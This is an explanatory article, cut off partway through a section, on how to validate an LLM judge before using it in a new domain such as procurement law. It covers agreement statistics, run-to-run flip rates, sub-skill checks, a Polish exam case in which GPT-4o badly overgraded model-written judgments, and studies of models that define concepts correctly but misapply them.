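# Validating an LLM judge before using it in a new domain

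## What an LLM judge is and how one is validated

An LLM judge is a large language model used with a prompt and settings to score, label or compare texts, most of which come from other language models. Developers use LLM judges because summaries, explanations and advice rarely have one right answer that a simple program could check, and competent human readers are slow and expensive. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define the practice broadly as using language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences.

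*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with those of 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, on pairs of chatbot answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Many teams came to accept LLM judges as a substitute for human raters largely because of results like these.

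### What goes in and what comes out

A judge receives the item to evaluate, a set of instructions, and sometimes a reference answer, which is a correct or model answer to compare the item against. The instructions may contain a rubric: written criteria, with the points that each one earns. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, write the arrangement as a function,

$$(Y, E, F) = \mathrm{Eval}(T, C, X, R)$$

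where the inputs are the type of evaluation T, the criteria C, the item X and any references R, and the outputs are a result Y, an explanation E and feedback F on how to improve the item. Validation, as usually practised, concerns Y. A fluent explanation can accompany a wrong verdict.

The judge's result comes in one of a few formats, and one invented example can illustrate the three common ones. A city publishes a tender notice. Bids are due at noon on 14 May, and bidders must show a turnover of at least €2 million in each of the last three years. Two models summarise the notice. Summary A gets both points right. Summary B reads better but states the turnover requirement as €2 million in total over three years, an error that could lead an ineligible firm to work for weeks on a bid.

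- **A score.** The prompt asks for a rating of the summary's accuracy from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A good judge might give A a 5 and B a 2.
- **A label.** The prompt asks whether the notice supports every statement in the summary, yes or no. The right output is "yes" for A and "no" for B.
- **A choice between two outputs.** The prompt shows both summaries and asks which is better. The right output is A.

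These prompts are close to templates that Gu and colleagues reprint for news articles and their summaries. A procurement lawyer's summary could be added to any of the prompts as a reference answer. The judge could then compare each summary with the lawyer's and would depend less on its own reading of the notice.

The formats are not interchangeable, so checking a judge's choices between pairs does not validate its scores. A choice between two outputs does not show whether either is acceptable. If both summaries misstated the deadline, one of them would still win. Converting between formats is also unsafe. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one output 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when comparing them side by side. It may also prefer output A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

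### Ordinary validation, step by step

Validation means comparing a judge's verdicts with trusted labels to find out how far one can rely on the verdicts for a stated use. The usual procedure is to have people label a sample of outputs, run the judge on the same outputs, and compare the results.

How often a judge agrees with human labellers depends partly on which cases are in the sample. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened, although the judge and the labellers stayed the same. A team that fills its sample with easy cases will therefore get an inflated agreement rate. A local validation uses a sample of the outputs the judge will later assess, from the same domain. Domain here means the subject matter, such as procurement law or dietetics.

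Labelling is the main expense in validating a judge. In a thorough example, *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, which included technical support questions and corporate documents. Three annotators compared every answer with a reference answer and marked it right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0). The annotators first completed a pilot of 350 tasks and had to reach 80% accuracy to continue. Having three people mark each item costs three times as much as having one, but it makes it possible to measure how far competent people agree.

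The researchers then ran 54 LLM judges on the same comparisons. The last step is to compare the LLM verdicts with the human ones, using the agreement between humans as the benchmark. If two experts disagree on a tenth of the items, no judge can match both of them perfectly. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (September 2026) is an example of what is now ordinary good practice. It compares its LLM judges with the pooled labels of five experts on three aspects of the outputs, and reports the agreement between judge and experts next to the agreement between individual experts. On all three aspects, the judge fell within the human range.

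### Measures of agreement, and what each one misses

Raw agreement is the share of items that the judge and a human label the same way. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the judge does not distinguish good answers from bad ones. For example, if experts pass 90 of 100 answers and a judge passes all 100, raw agreement is 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the two raters' label frequencies would produce by chance:

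$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To get $p_e$, one multiplies the two raters' frequencies for each label and adds the products. In the example, the experts pass 0.9 of the answers and fail 0.1, while the judge passes all of them, so $p_e = 0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so the numerator is zero and kappa is too. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

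Two further numbers show which kinds of error a judge makes. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. The table compares it with two other invented judges that have the same raw agreement on the same 100 answers.

| Judge | Good answers passed (of 90) | Bad answers failed (of 10) | Raw agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
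|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Catches half the bad answers | 85 | 5 | 90% | 94% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Catches every bad answer | 80 | 10 | 90% | 89% | 100% | 0.62 |

For checking tender summaries, the first judge is worthless and the third is quite useful, though it sends some good summaries back for a second look. Raw agreement alone would make all these judges look equally good.

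Real judges have come close to the first row of the invented case. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. Human experts found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid. A judge exactly at those two limits would have a raw agreement of about 91% and a kappa of about 0.24, while a judge that passed everything would have a higher raw agreement, 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, but the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. Jain and colleagues stress that the study covers only one domain, and newer models have come out since. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) gives an older example, in which Claude 2.1 matched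 human ratings 79% of the time, while kappa between the humans and the various models was between 0.34 and 0.44.

Sensitivity and specificity matter separately because they distort totals in different directions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the effect. If a fraction θ of a model's answers is truly correct, and the judge has sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, the share of answers that the judge will pass on average is

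$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a model that is right half the time will appear to be right 60% of the time, and a model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 84% of the time. The true gap of 40 percentage points between them shrinks to 24. Knowing both rates makes it possible to invert the formula and recover the model's true accuracy, θ, which is one reason *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting them next to any judge's score.

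A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common bad outputs are. A judge that correctly labels 95% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.90 on a sample that is half good and half bad, but about 0.41 on a sample that is 98% good. Kappas from different samples are therefore hard to compare without knowing the proportion of bad outputs in each.

For scores, researchers often report correlation, usually Pearson's r, which is 1 when the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the human ones. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a judge that marks every summary exactly one point below the experts has a correlation of 1 and a raw agreement of zero. That offset doesn't affect the ranking of two models, but it can change which summaries reach a pass mark. Han and colleagues measured both correlation and agreement for 54 judges. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of at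 least 0.80 with the human consensus, but nine of those 36 fell short when the researchers compared the judges' kappas with the human ones.

Exact agreement on a scale can understate how closely a judge matches experts, because it counts a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the expert gave a 5. Weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the judge and the experts gave the same mark on a five-level scale only 66.7% of the time, but the weighted kappa was 0.84 because most of the disagreements were small.

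By one widely used convention, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is labelled "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The ranges found in practice are more informative than these labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports raw agreement with experts of 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies and kappa of 0.59 to 0.88 across 10. Whether a kappa of 0.59 is good enough depends on the consequences of the judge's errors.

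### A judge can be consistent and wrong

The judge's verdict often varies, although everything above treats it as fixed. Reliability is whether the judge gives the same verdict when somebody repeats the measurement. Validity is whether the verdicts measure what people take them to measure. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, counts validity as a component of reliability, so it helps to check which of the two a paper is describing.

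*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured reliability in the narrow sense. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged which of two answers was better for each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. A question's flip rate is the share of runs that departed from the majority verdict, so if a judge picks the first answer 43 times and the second 7 times, the flip rate is 14%. The average flip rate across both judges was 13.6%.

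Flip rates varied widely around that average. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about a quarter of the questions had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also declare a tie. The average also understates how often two single runs would contradict each other. When runs split 43 to 7, two picked at random disagree about 24% of the time.

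There are good reasons not to generalize the 13.6% to other judges. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of nearly equal quality. He also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the flipping may reflect sensitivity to order rather than randomness in the model. Setting the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero cut the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both are also small models from one company, well behind the current frontier. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and this side result seems likely to hold more widely. Validation therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and settings, and a judge with a rewritten prompt has to be validated again.

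Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce unreliability. In the same experiment, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the verdict of all 50 runs 95% of the time on average. But the verdict of all 50 runs only shows which answer the judge usually gives. Yagubyan had no human labels for these items, so he could not check whether that answer was right, and more runs would not have helped.

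A consistent judge is not necessarily a correct one. A judge that passes everything has a flip rate of zero, but its kappa is also zero. Less extreme cases occur in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.979 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect, but reversed its verdict on 36.7% of hard pairs when the two answers swapped places. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 2.0%. Zheng and colleagues raised this concern early on. Adding worked examples to the prompt increased GPT-4's consistency under swapped order from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they did not make this their default, partly because higher consistency need not mean higher accuracy. Unreliability does still limit validity, since a judge whose verdict on an item is random cannot be trusted on that item.

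### Two questions that follow

Suppose a judge has been tested on a sample of chatbot answers and has done well on all of these measures. Its verdicts were consistent, and its kappa with human raters matched the kappa between human raters. The city's procurement office now wants to use it to judge summaries of tender notices.

Validating a judge includes checking that it has the sub-skills, or abilities, that its verdicts depend on. To mark Summary B as failing, the judge must find the turnover rule in a long notice and distinguish between two legal conditions, "in each of the last three years" and "in total over three years". A judge could agree with people about chatbot answers without having either sub-skill.

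Whether evidence from the earlier task counts here is a question of transfer, which means taking a validation result from one task or domain as evidence about another. In the city's case, both the domain and the task type (what the judge has to decide) have changed. On MT-Bench, the judge had to decide which answer people would prefer, but the procurement office needs it to decide whether a summary is correct. There was early evidence that a judge can match people's preferences without reliably identifying correct answers. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of hard pairs in which one answer is objectively right, a judge using GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 56.57%, not far above guessing.

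## Testing the sub-skills: extracting facts and explaining domain terms

To judge Summary B correctly, the judge has to find the turnover rule, find the matching statement in the summary, understand that "turnover" means a firm's sales revenue and not its profit, tell the two versions of the rule apart, and treat the difference as serious enough to fail the summary. A mistake in any of these sub-skills can produce a wrong verdict, and the verdict alone doesn't show which one failed.

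A sub-skill check tests a single ability, such as extracting facts or explaining domain terms, on items with known right answers before anyone uses the judge. Such checks are often cheap because they don't require paying an expert. For example, any careful reader can write down the closing dates of 100 tender notices, but deciding whether 100 summaries are good enough takes a procurement lawyer.

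### Matching checks to sub-skills

Some judge prompts already divide a judgement into smaller ones. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, includes a prompt that gives the judge one row from a longer answer. The judge must decide whether the row reflects the answer faithfully and whether it is factually correct, ignoring whether the answer is complete. The judge can make the first decision by comparing the two texts, but the second depends on what it knows about the subject. A team could therefore test text comparison and subject knowledge with separate sets of items.

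Li and colleagues say legal work requires a deep understanding of the particular jurisdiction's legal framework, command of complex legal language, and rigorous logical reasoning. Short questions with an answer key can test much of the first two. Reasoning is harder to test separately because almost any test of it also involves facts and terms. For tender notices, the checks might look like this.

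| Sub-skill | Example item | Source of the right answer | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | On what date do bids close? | A careful reader of the notice | Accuracy, or F1 for yes/no fields |
| Terminology | How does a selection criterion differ from an award criterion? | A procurement specialist, who marks the model's definitions | Share of definitions marked correct |
| Domain knowledge | A multiple-choice question from a professional exam | The official answer key | Accuracy, compared with guessing and with the pass mark |

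Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right. It misleads when one answer is rare, for the same reason that raw agreement does. Suppose 10 of 100 notices require a deposit, and a model flags 8 notices, 6 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 94%, but a model that never flags anything would reach 90%. F1 avoids this by combining two other numbers. Precision is the share of flagged notices that really require a deposit (6 of 8, or 75%), and recall is the share of notices requiring a deposit that the model flagged (6 of 10, or 60%). F1 is their harmonic mean:

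$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The model that never flags anything has a recall of zero and, by the usual convention, an F1 of zero. But F1 depends on which answer counts as positive. If "no deposit" is the positive answer, the same model has an F1 of about 0.97. Researchers who test many fields often report macro F1, the plain average of the fields' F1 scores, in which an easy field counts as much as a hard one.

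### What a pass rules out

Failing a sub-skill test is stronger evidence about a judge than passing one. A judge that misreads a quarter of all deadlines can't reliably check whether summaries state them correctly, but passing the test rules out only one cause of failure.

Suppose a verdict depends on five independent steps, and the judge performs each one correctly 97% of the time. All five will be right in 86% of cases. Now add a sixth step that nobody tested, at which the judge succeeds only 60% of the time:

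$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86 \qquad\qquad 0.97^5 \times 0.60 \approx 0.52$$

The judge passed five checks with scores most teams would be happy with, but it gets the full chain of steps right only about half the time.

The assumption that mistakes are independent matters less here than it might seem, because the untested step has the largest effect on the result either way. If the mistakes cluster in the same difficult documents, more of the remaining cases are free of error, but the share can't exceed 60%, the success rate of the weakest step. If the mistakes never overlap, the share falls to 45%.

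This arithmetic doesn't predict the judge's accuracy, for two reasons. The first is that a wrong step can still lead to a right verdict. If a notice gives 14 May as the deadline, the judge misreads it as 15 May and the summary gives 21 May, the judge will correctly mark the summary as wrong. With a yes/no verdict, if half the chains with a wrong step still end in the right answer, the 52% above becomes 76% correct verdicts. A judge with a broken step can therefore score fairly well on a sample full of large errors, then fail on summaries that are off by a day.

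A reference answer can also make a sub-skill unnecessary. If the prompt includes a procurement lawyer's summary as the reference, a judge's poor score on extracting facts from notices matters less. The judge still has to match statements in that summary with statements in the one it is grading, so a useful check would test that.

Small samples also limit what you can conclude from a good score. At the 95% confidence level, a model that makes no mistakes on 100 items could still have a true error rate of about 3%, which is the rate assumed for each of the five good steps above.

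### A judge that could extract facts but not grade judgments

In Poland, a bidder who believes a public buyer has broken the procurement rules can appeal to the National Appeal Chamber. Lawyers who want to join the Chamber take a 50-question knowledge test, write a judgment on a set case in 120 minutes, and attend an interview. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the first two parts of the 2025 exam after the human candidates had finished. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller open model trained mainly on Polish text. The official examining committee marked the models' work, and the researchers then had an LLM judge, GPT-4o, mark the three written judgments.

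GPT-4o had also taken part in an earlier extraction test, so the study reports both its score on a sub-skill and its performance as a judge. Karp and colleagues ran that test for a different purpose, which was to find out which models could handle the formal part of an appeal, such as checking whether the bidder filed in time and paid the right fee.

In the extraction test, the models had to fill in fields for 101 cases, such as the filing date, the fee paid, the fee due, and whether the contract notice had appeared in the national bulletin or the EU's official journal. A script collected the right answers, and a researcher then checked every entry against the source documents. GPT-4o averaged 95.9% macro F1 on the seven yes/no fields and 97.0% accuracy on the nine others. It made no mistakes on five fields, including the filing date and the publication date.

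GPT-4o scored lowest, with an F1 of 84.6%, on the field that required it to decide whether there were grounds to close the case without a full judgment, for example because the bidder had withdrawn its allegations. Its scores were also a little lower on the fee due (94.1%) and the date from which the time limit runs (95.1%), both of which require applying a rule to the facts. These results suggest that GPT-4o may be less accurate on fields that require more than copying. However, Bielik, the weakest model overall, reached 95.2% on the field where GPT-4o scored lowest, and the reported scores imply a difference of only about six cases.

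Some of the high scores are weak evidence of ability. Claude 4 Sonnet made one mistake in determining whether the buyer had received a copy of the appeal, and its F1 was 99.5%. That is possible only if the answer was "yes" in at least 90% of the cases, so a model that always answered "yes" would also have scored well. Karp and colleagues suggest that several models got identical scores because the dataset was small or the task was trivial.

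The test also provides a real chain of steps. To work out whether an appeal was in time, the system needed the filing date, the start of the time limit, its length, and whether the law counted it in days or months. GPT-4o's accuracies on these fields were 100%, 95.1%, 98.0% and 100%, so it got all four right in 93% to 95% of cases, depending on how its mistakes overlapped. Ordinary code then calculated the deadline, so the model could not fail at that step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that language models can often state a correct algorithm but then fail to carry it out, which some researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Running the algorithm in an external interpreter avoids this problem.

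For the grading test, the researchers used the committee's official documents to draw up eight criteria worth 100 points in total. In the prompt, they gave GPT-4o this rubric and a list of twelve correct findings on the case, most with the relevant articles of law, and told it to read with the critical eye of a senior judge. The table gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (points available) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
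|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Factual analysis (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Flow of logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style, four criteria (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| **Total (100)** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

A candidate needs at least 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. The committee failed all three models, while GPT-4o gave each of them well over 50 points. The committee's marks for the best and worst judgments differed by 29 points, but GPT-4o's differed by only 5, and it scored Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's. GPT-4o's marks hardly depended on the text, since giving about 88 points to anything resembling a court judgment would have produced nearly the same results.

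Over the three texts, GPT-4o gave 188 points more than the committee. Of those, 84 were for legal provisions, 62 for factual analysis and only 16 for the flow of logic. Karp and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to GPT-4o's high marks for legal provisions and logic, but in their figures factual analysis contributed far more than logic. GPT-4o and the committee gave similar marks for language, except on Bielik's text, which the committee marked down there too.

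The central issue in the case was an incomplete document in a bid. According to the list of correct findings, Article 107(2) of the procurement law obliged the buyer to ask the bidder to complete it. Bielik's judgment relied on Article 107(3) instead, and the committee concluded that it had misidentified the core legal issue. GPT-4o's comments on Bielik's text note the error and give the right article next to the wrong one, but they describe it as a "minor discrepancy", and GPT-4o still gave 28 out of 30 for legal provisions. So in this case GPT-4o found the relevant passage and compared it correctly with the reference, but misjudged how much the error mattered, which an extraction test could not have revealed.

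GPT-4o also missed other errors in its comments. The committee found that Claude's judgment cited articles that do not exist, but GPT-4o described Claude's provisions as "correctly referenced". The list of findings named only the articles that mattered to the correct solution, so GPT-4o could not use it to check whether other articles existed. It would have needed the statute or accurate recall of it.

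Karp and colleagues also report that all three judgments named a three-member panel when the case called for a single member, but they write the reverse in their notes on Claude's text. The list of findings included the permitted reduction to a single member. GPT-4o's comments on the construction of the judgments cover headings, numbering and organisation, but not the panel.

The prompt may have made matters worse by requiring GPT-4o to give the points for each criterion before listing the deficiencies meant to justify them. GPT-4o writes its output in order and has no separate reasoning stage, so it couldn't use that list when choosing the points. The study didn't test the reverse order, so the size of any effect is unknown.

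### The knowledge test

Exam questions are the obvious way to test whether a judge knows the law well enough to spot an invented article. Karp and colleagues gave such questions to the three models whose work GPT-4o graded, but not to GPT-4o itself.

The models answered 249 questions from earlier exams and all 50 from the 2025 exam. Most questions had three options, so guessing would earn roughly a third of the points. The researchers tested the models without documents and with several retrieval systems, which search a collection of legal texts and add the relevant passages to the prompt.

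| Model | Earlier exams, no documents | Earlier exams, advanced retrieval | 2025 exam, no documents | 2025 exam, advanced retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.9% | 88.4% | 72% | 74% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.5% | 85.1% | 64% | 40% |
| Bielik 2.6 | 65.9% | 77.4% | 64% | 70% |

Claude scored 40%, with 20 of the 50 questions right, but a limit on how fast it could be queried meant it reached only 30 of them in the hour allowed. Even the better results did not impress the committee, which had expected more than 90% from a candidate with access to the full body of law.

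These scores would have been a poor guide to the written part. Models that got about two-thirds or more of the answers right without documents received no points from the committee for their use of legal provisions. Picking the right option from three is easier than deciding which article governs a dispute and arguing from it. A high score by GPT-4o would therefore not have been enough to qualify it as a grader, although a low one would have been a good reason to doubt it. Whether a model can grade answers to questions it cannot solve is a separate problem.

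The set-up also changed the scores considerably. On the 2025 questions, a simpler retrieval system raised GPT-4.1 to 84% and lowered Claude to 54%, even though both received the same passages. The advanced system had worked best for every model on the earlier exams, but not for GPT-4.1 or Bielik on the new one. With 50 questions, a score in the seventies has a margin of error of about 12 points, so some of this movement is noise. Even so, a knowledge check should run under the conditions in which the judge will work. GPT-4o graded the judgments without access to a legal database, so a test with retrieval would have overstated the knowledge it could draw on.

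A good result in one part of a field also doesn't guarantee a good result in another. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and a single model's results still vary widely across the material.

### How far the Polish result reaches

In the study, one judge, GPT-4o, marked three texts on one case using one prompt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results don't show how current models would grade the same judgments. Comparisons of newer judges with experts in other fields are more direct evidence of that. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a judge with good extraction scores must also grade well.

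The extraction test also differed from the grading task. It used descriptions of cases rather than the judgments that GPT-4o later marked, and it used separate prompts for particular fields or small groups of them, whereas the grading prompt required eight marks on a long document at once. The list of correct findings had also removed much of the need to extract facts from the case. A closer check would have asked GPT-4o to identify which articles each judgment relied on, how many panel members it specified, and who it ordered to pay the costs.

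One criterion has two different labels. The rubric in the judge's prompt awards 10 points for the formulation of the operative part (the section of a judgment that contains the order), but the results table reports those points under "logic flow". The committee and GPT-4o may therefore have marked different things. Leaving the criterion out changes little. The committee's totals become 30, 25 and 8 out of 90, and GPT-4o's become 78, 81 and 76.

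The committee's marks are also an imperfect reference. Its members knew that AI had written the texts, because legal restrictions on the exam questions ruled out a blind comparison. They maintained that this made no difference because the texts were so far below human work. The study also has only one committee mark for each criterion, so we can't tell how far two examiners would have differed. Neither problem seems likely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

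### Defining a term and applying it

Nobody asked GPT-4o to explain Article 107(3) before it graded the judgments, though it may well have been able to. A terminology check's usefulness depends on whether a model that can explain a concept will also apply it correctly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues set out to measure this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

They start from the reason that short exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that assigns 1 to whatever fits the concept and 0 to whatever does not, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which form a set $\mathcal{F}_h$ together with the correct one. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write it wrongly, always in the same way. A few well-chosen questions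 can therefore expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set $S$ of such questions a keystone:

$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

The inference holds only for interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. If language models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this potemkin understanding. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

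The main experiment used 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each of seven models defined every concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions. The models then classified examples as genuine or not, generated new examples under set constraints, and edited examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples for classification. For the biases, psychologists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

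The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate" is how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly. Overall, it was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The generation and editing figures are plain error rates. For classification, the models misclassified about 28% of the examples, but the researchers doubled this rate so that 1 would mean no better than chance, since guessing on a yes/no question is wrong half the time.

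Classification is the task closest to judging, since a judge often has to decide whether a text contains a particular fault. The models scored 72% on classification, where random guessing scores 50%. A team that relied only on the definitions would have expected a much higher score.

The rates also varied by domain. Averaged over the seven models, the raw classification error rate was about 21% for game theory, 27% for literary techniques and 35% for psychological biases. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model which reasons at length before answering, misclassified 9% of the game theory examples and 41% of the bias examples. Doing well on one field's terms is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another's.

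Critics could object that one definition is too easy a test, so Mancoridis and colleagues ran another analysis in which a model also had to make a number of correct classifications before being credited with the concept. They then tested the model on ten more questions. The stricter requirement improved performance only modestly.

**Consistency.** In a second experiment, nine models generated true and false examples of each concept, then classified them in a separate query. Once the doubling is undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and the reasoning model o3-mini in under 2%. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2%, but in the main experiment it misclassified about 24% of the examples whose concepts it had defined correctly. Judges with high repeatability and low accuracy show the same pattern.

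The researchers also automated the procedure with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The models wrote related questions, answered them, wrote subtly wrong answers, and graded all the answers. Their grades differed from the expected result 31% of the time. A mismatch could come from a bad answer, a badly made deliberate error, or a bad grade, so this number is less useful for assessing a judge than the classification results.

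*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the premise about people, arguing that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so this gap is not unique to machines. It also criticises the doubling for making the numbers look larger and the experiment for lacking a human comparison group. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly. Its revised table overcorrects, because it also halves the generation and editing rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

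The lack of a human comparison seriously weakens any claim about how machines differ from people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) revisited an earlier finding that models understand simple English sentences less well than people do. When people read the same sentences with rereading restricted, their accuracy fell to 73%, below GPT-4's 81%. The newer o1 made no mistakes.

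This objection matters less to someone choosing a judge. The procurement office needs to know whether the judge applies a term correctly, whether or not a law student might also get it wrong. Doubtful labels are a bigger worry. People can disagree about whether the writer of a Reddit post shows the "spotlight effect", an exaggerated sense of being noticed, and the answer key relies on a majority vote of three psychologists. Doubtful labels could account for part of the 35% error rate for biases. They are a much less plausible explanation in game theory, where the definitions are mathematical and the models still got about a fifth of the examples wrong.

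### The gap in more recent tests

The models in the Potemkin experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. More recent work has found similar gaps with different tests, but none involves marking other models' definitions and then checking their use as a judge.

*KLEAR* (2026) compares eight models on Korean questions that require the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. On 30 sets of matched questions, none of the eight did better at the hardest level than at the level below. The researchers also sorted the errors by cause. For the three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37.3% of errors at the easiest level to 76.9% at the hardest, while failures of knowledge became less common. An exam that tests only recall would miss most of the errors at the hardest level.

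The gap can be much wider than in the Potemkin results. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model correctly identified characters' mental states in short stories 99.4% of the time, but correctly answered questions that depended on those states only 27.5% of the time. The gap varied considerably by model and question type, and part of it could be closed, in some cases just by adding worked examples to the prompt. A judge that defines a term well but misapplies it may therefore need a better prompt rather than a replacement, though the new prompt would also need to be validated.

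*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) examines how models decide whether to call a tool such as a calculator. It traces individual mistakes and finds that most arise between recognising the need for a tool and acting on it. Tool use is very different from grading, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested language models on reading maths tutoring dialogues and assigning each student's problem to a category, such as "Conceptual Gap" for a student who has not understood the underlying idea. Whichever other category was correct, the most common mistake for three of the models was to choose "Conceptual Gap". In one dialogue, the student's message broke off after two correct division facts. This was too little evidence for any diagnosis, but all three models chose "Conceptual Gap". Comparing the models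 only with one another would have made this shared error look correct.

A definition test is unlikely to catch that kind of mistake, because the models could define a term well and still apply it too freely. A check with only true examples wouldn't catch it either. For the literary and game theory terms, Mancoridis and colleagues used ten examples per concept, half true and half false, and a procurement office could copy that design. Its false examples should be near misses, such as a rule about total turnover presented as a yearly minimum. Separate error rates for each term would then show which ones the judge overuses.

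GPT-4o's leniency over Article 107 suggests also checking how the judge weighs errors. An expert and the judge would each sort the same few dozen known mistakes into those that disqualify a text and those that only lower its score by a point or two. This needs no new outputs and only a few hours of the expert's time.

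## Whether a model can grade answers to questions it cannot solve

A team could have the judge do the whole task itself instead of testing sub-skills one by one. A model that can write a correct summary of a tender notice presumably has most of what it needs to check another one. Researchers study this by having a model answer a set of questions and, in separate queries, grade another model's answers to the same questions. For each question, they then compare whether the model answered correctly with whether it graded correctly.

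A model might be able to grade answers to questions it can't solve, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 gives the right number. But the model might also fail, because a judge that can't work out the answer has nothing to check against. A summary with the wrong turnover rule looks just like one with the right rule, so the judge has to read the notice correctly, which is most of the work of writing the summary.

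### Solving and grading, question by question

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges from the Llama, Gemma, Gemini and Mistral families, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B. The judges graded answers from three mostly weaker models, Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The 21 tasks were the 14 subjects of MMLU Pro (a hard multiple-choice benchmark), three sets of school maths problems, and four sets of human preferences between chatbot answers. Each task had 100 questions, so each judge graded 300 answers per task.

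In the preference tasks, answering the question also requires judging answers. A weak model picks which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and the judge decides whether that pick is correct.

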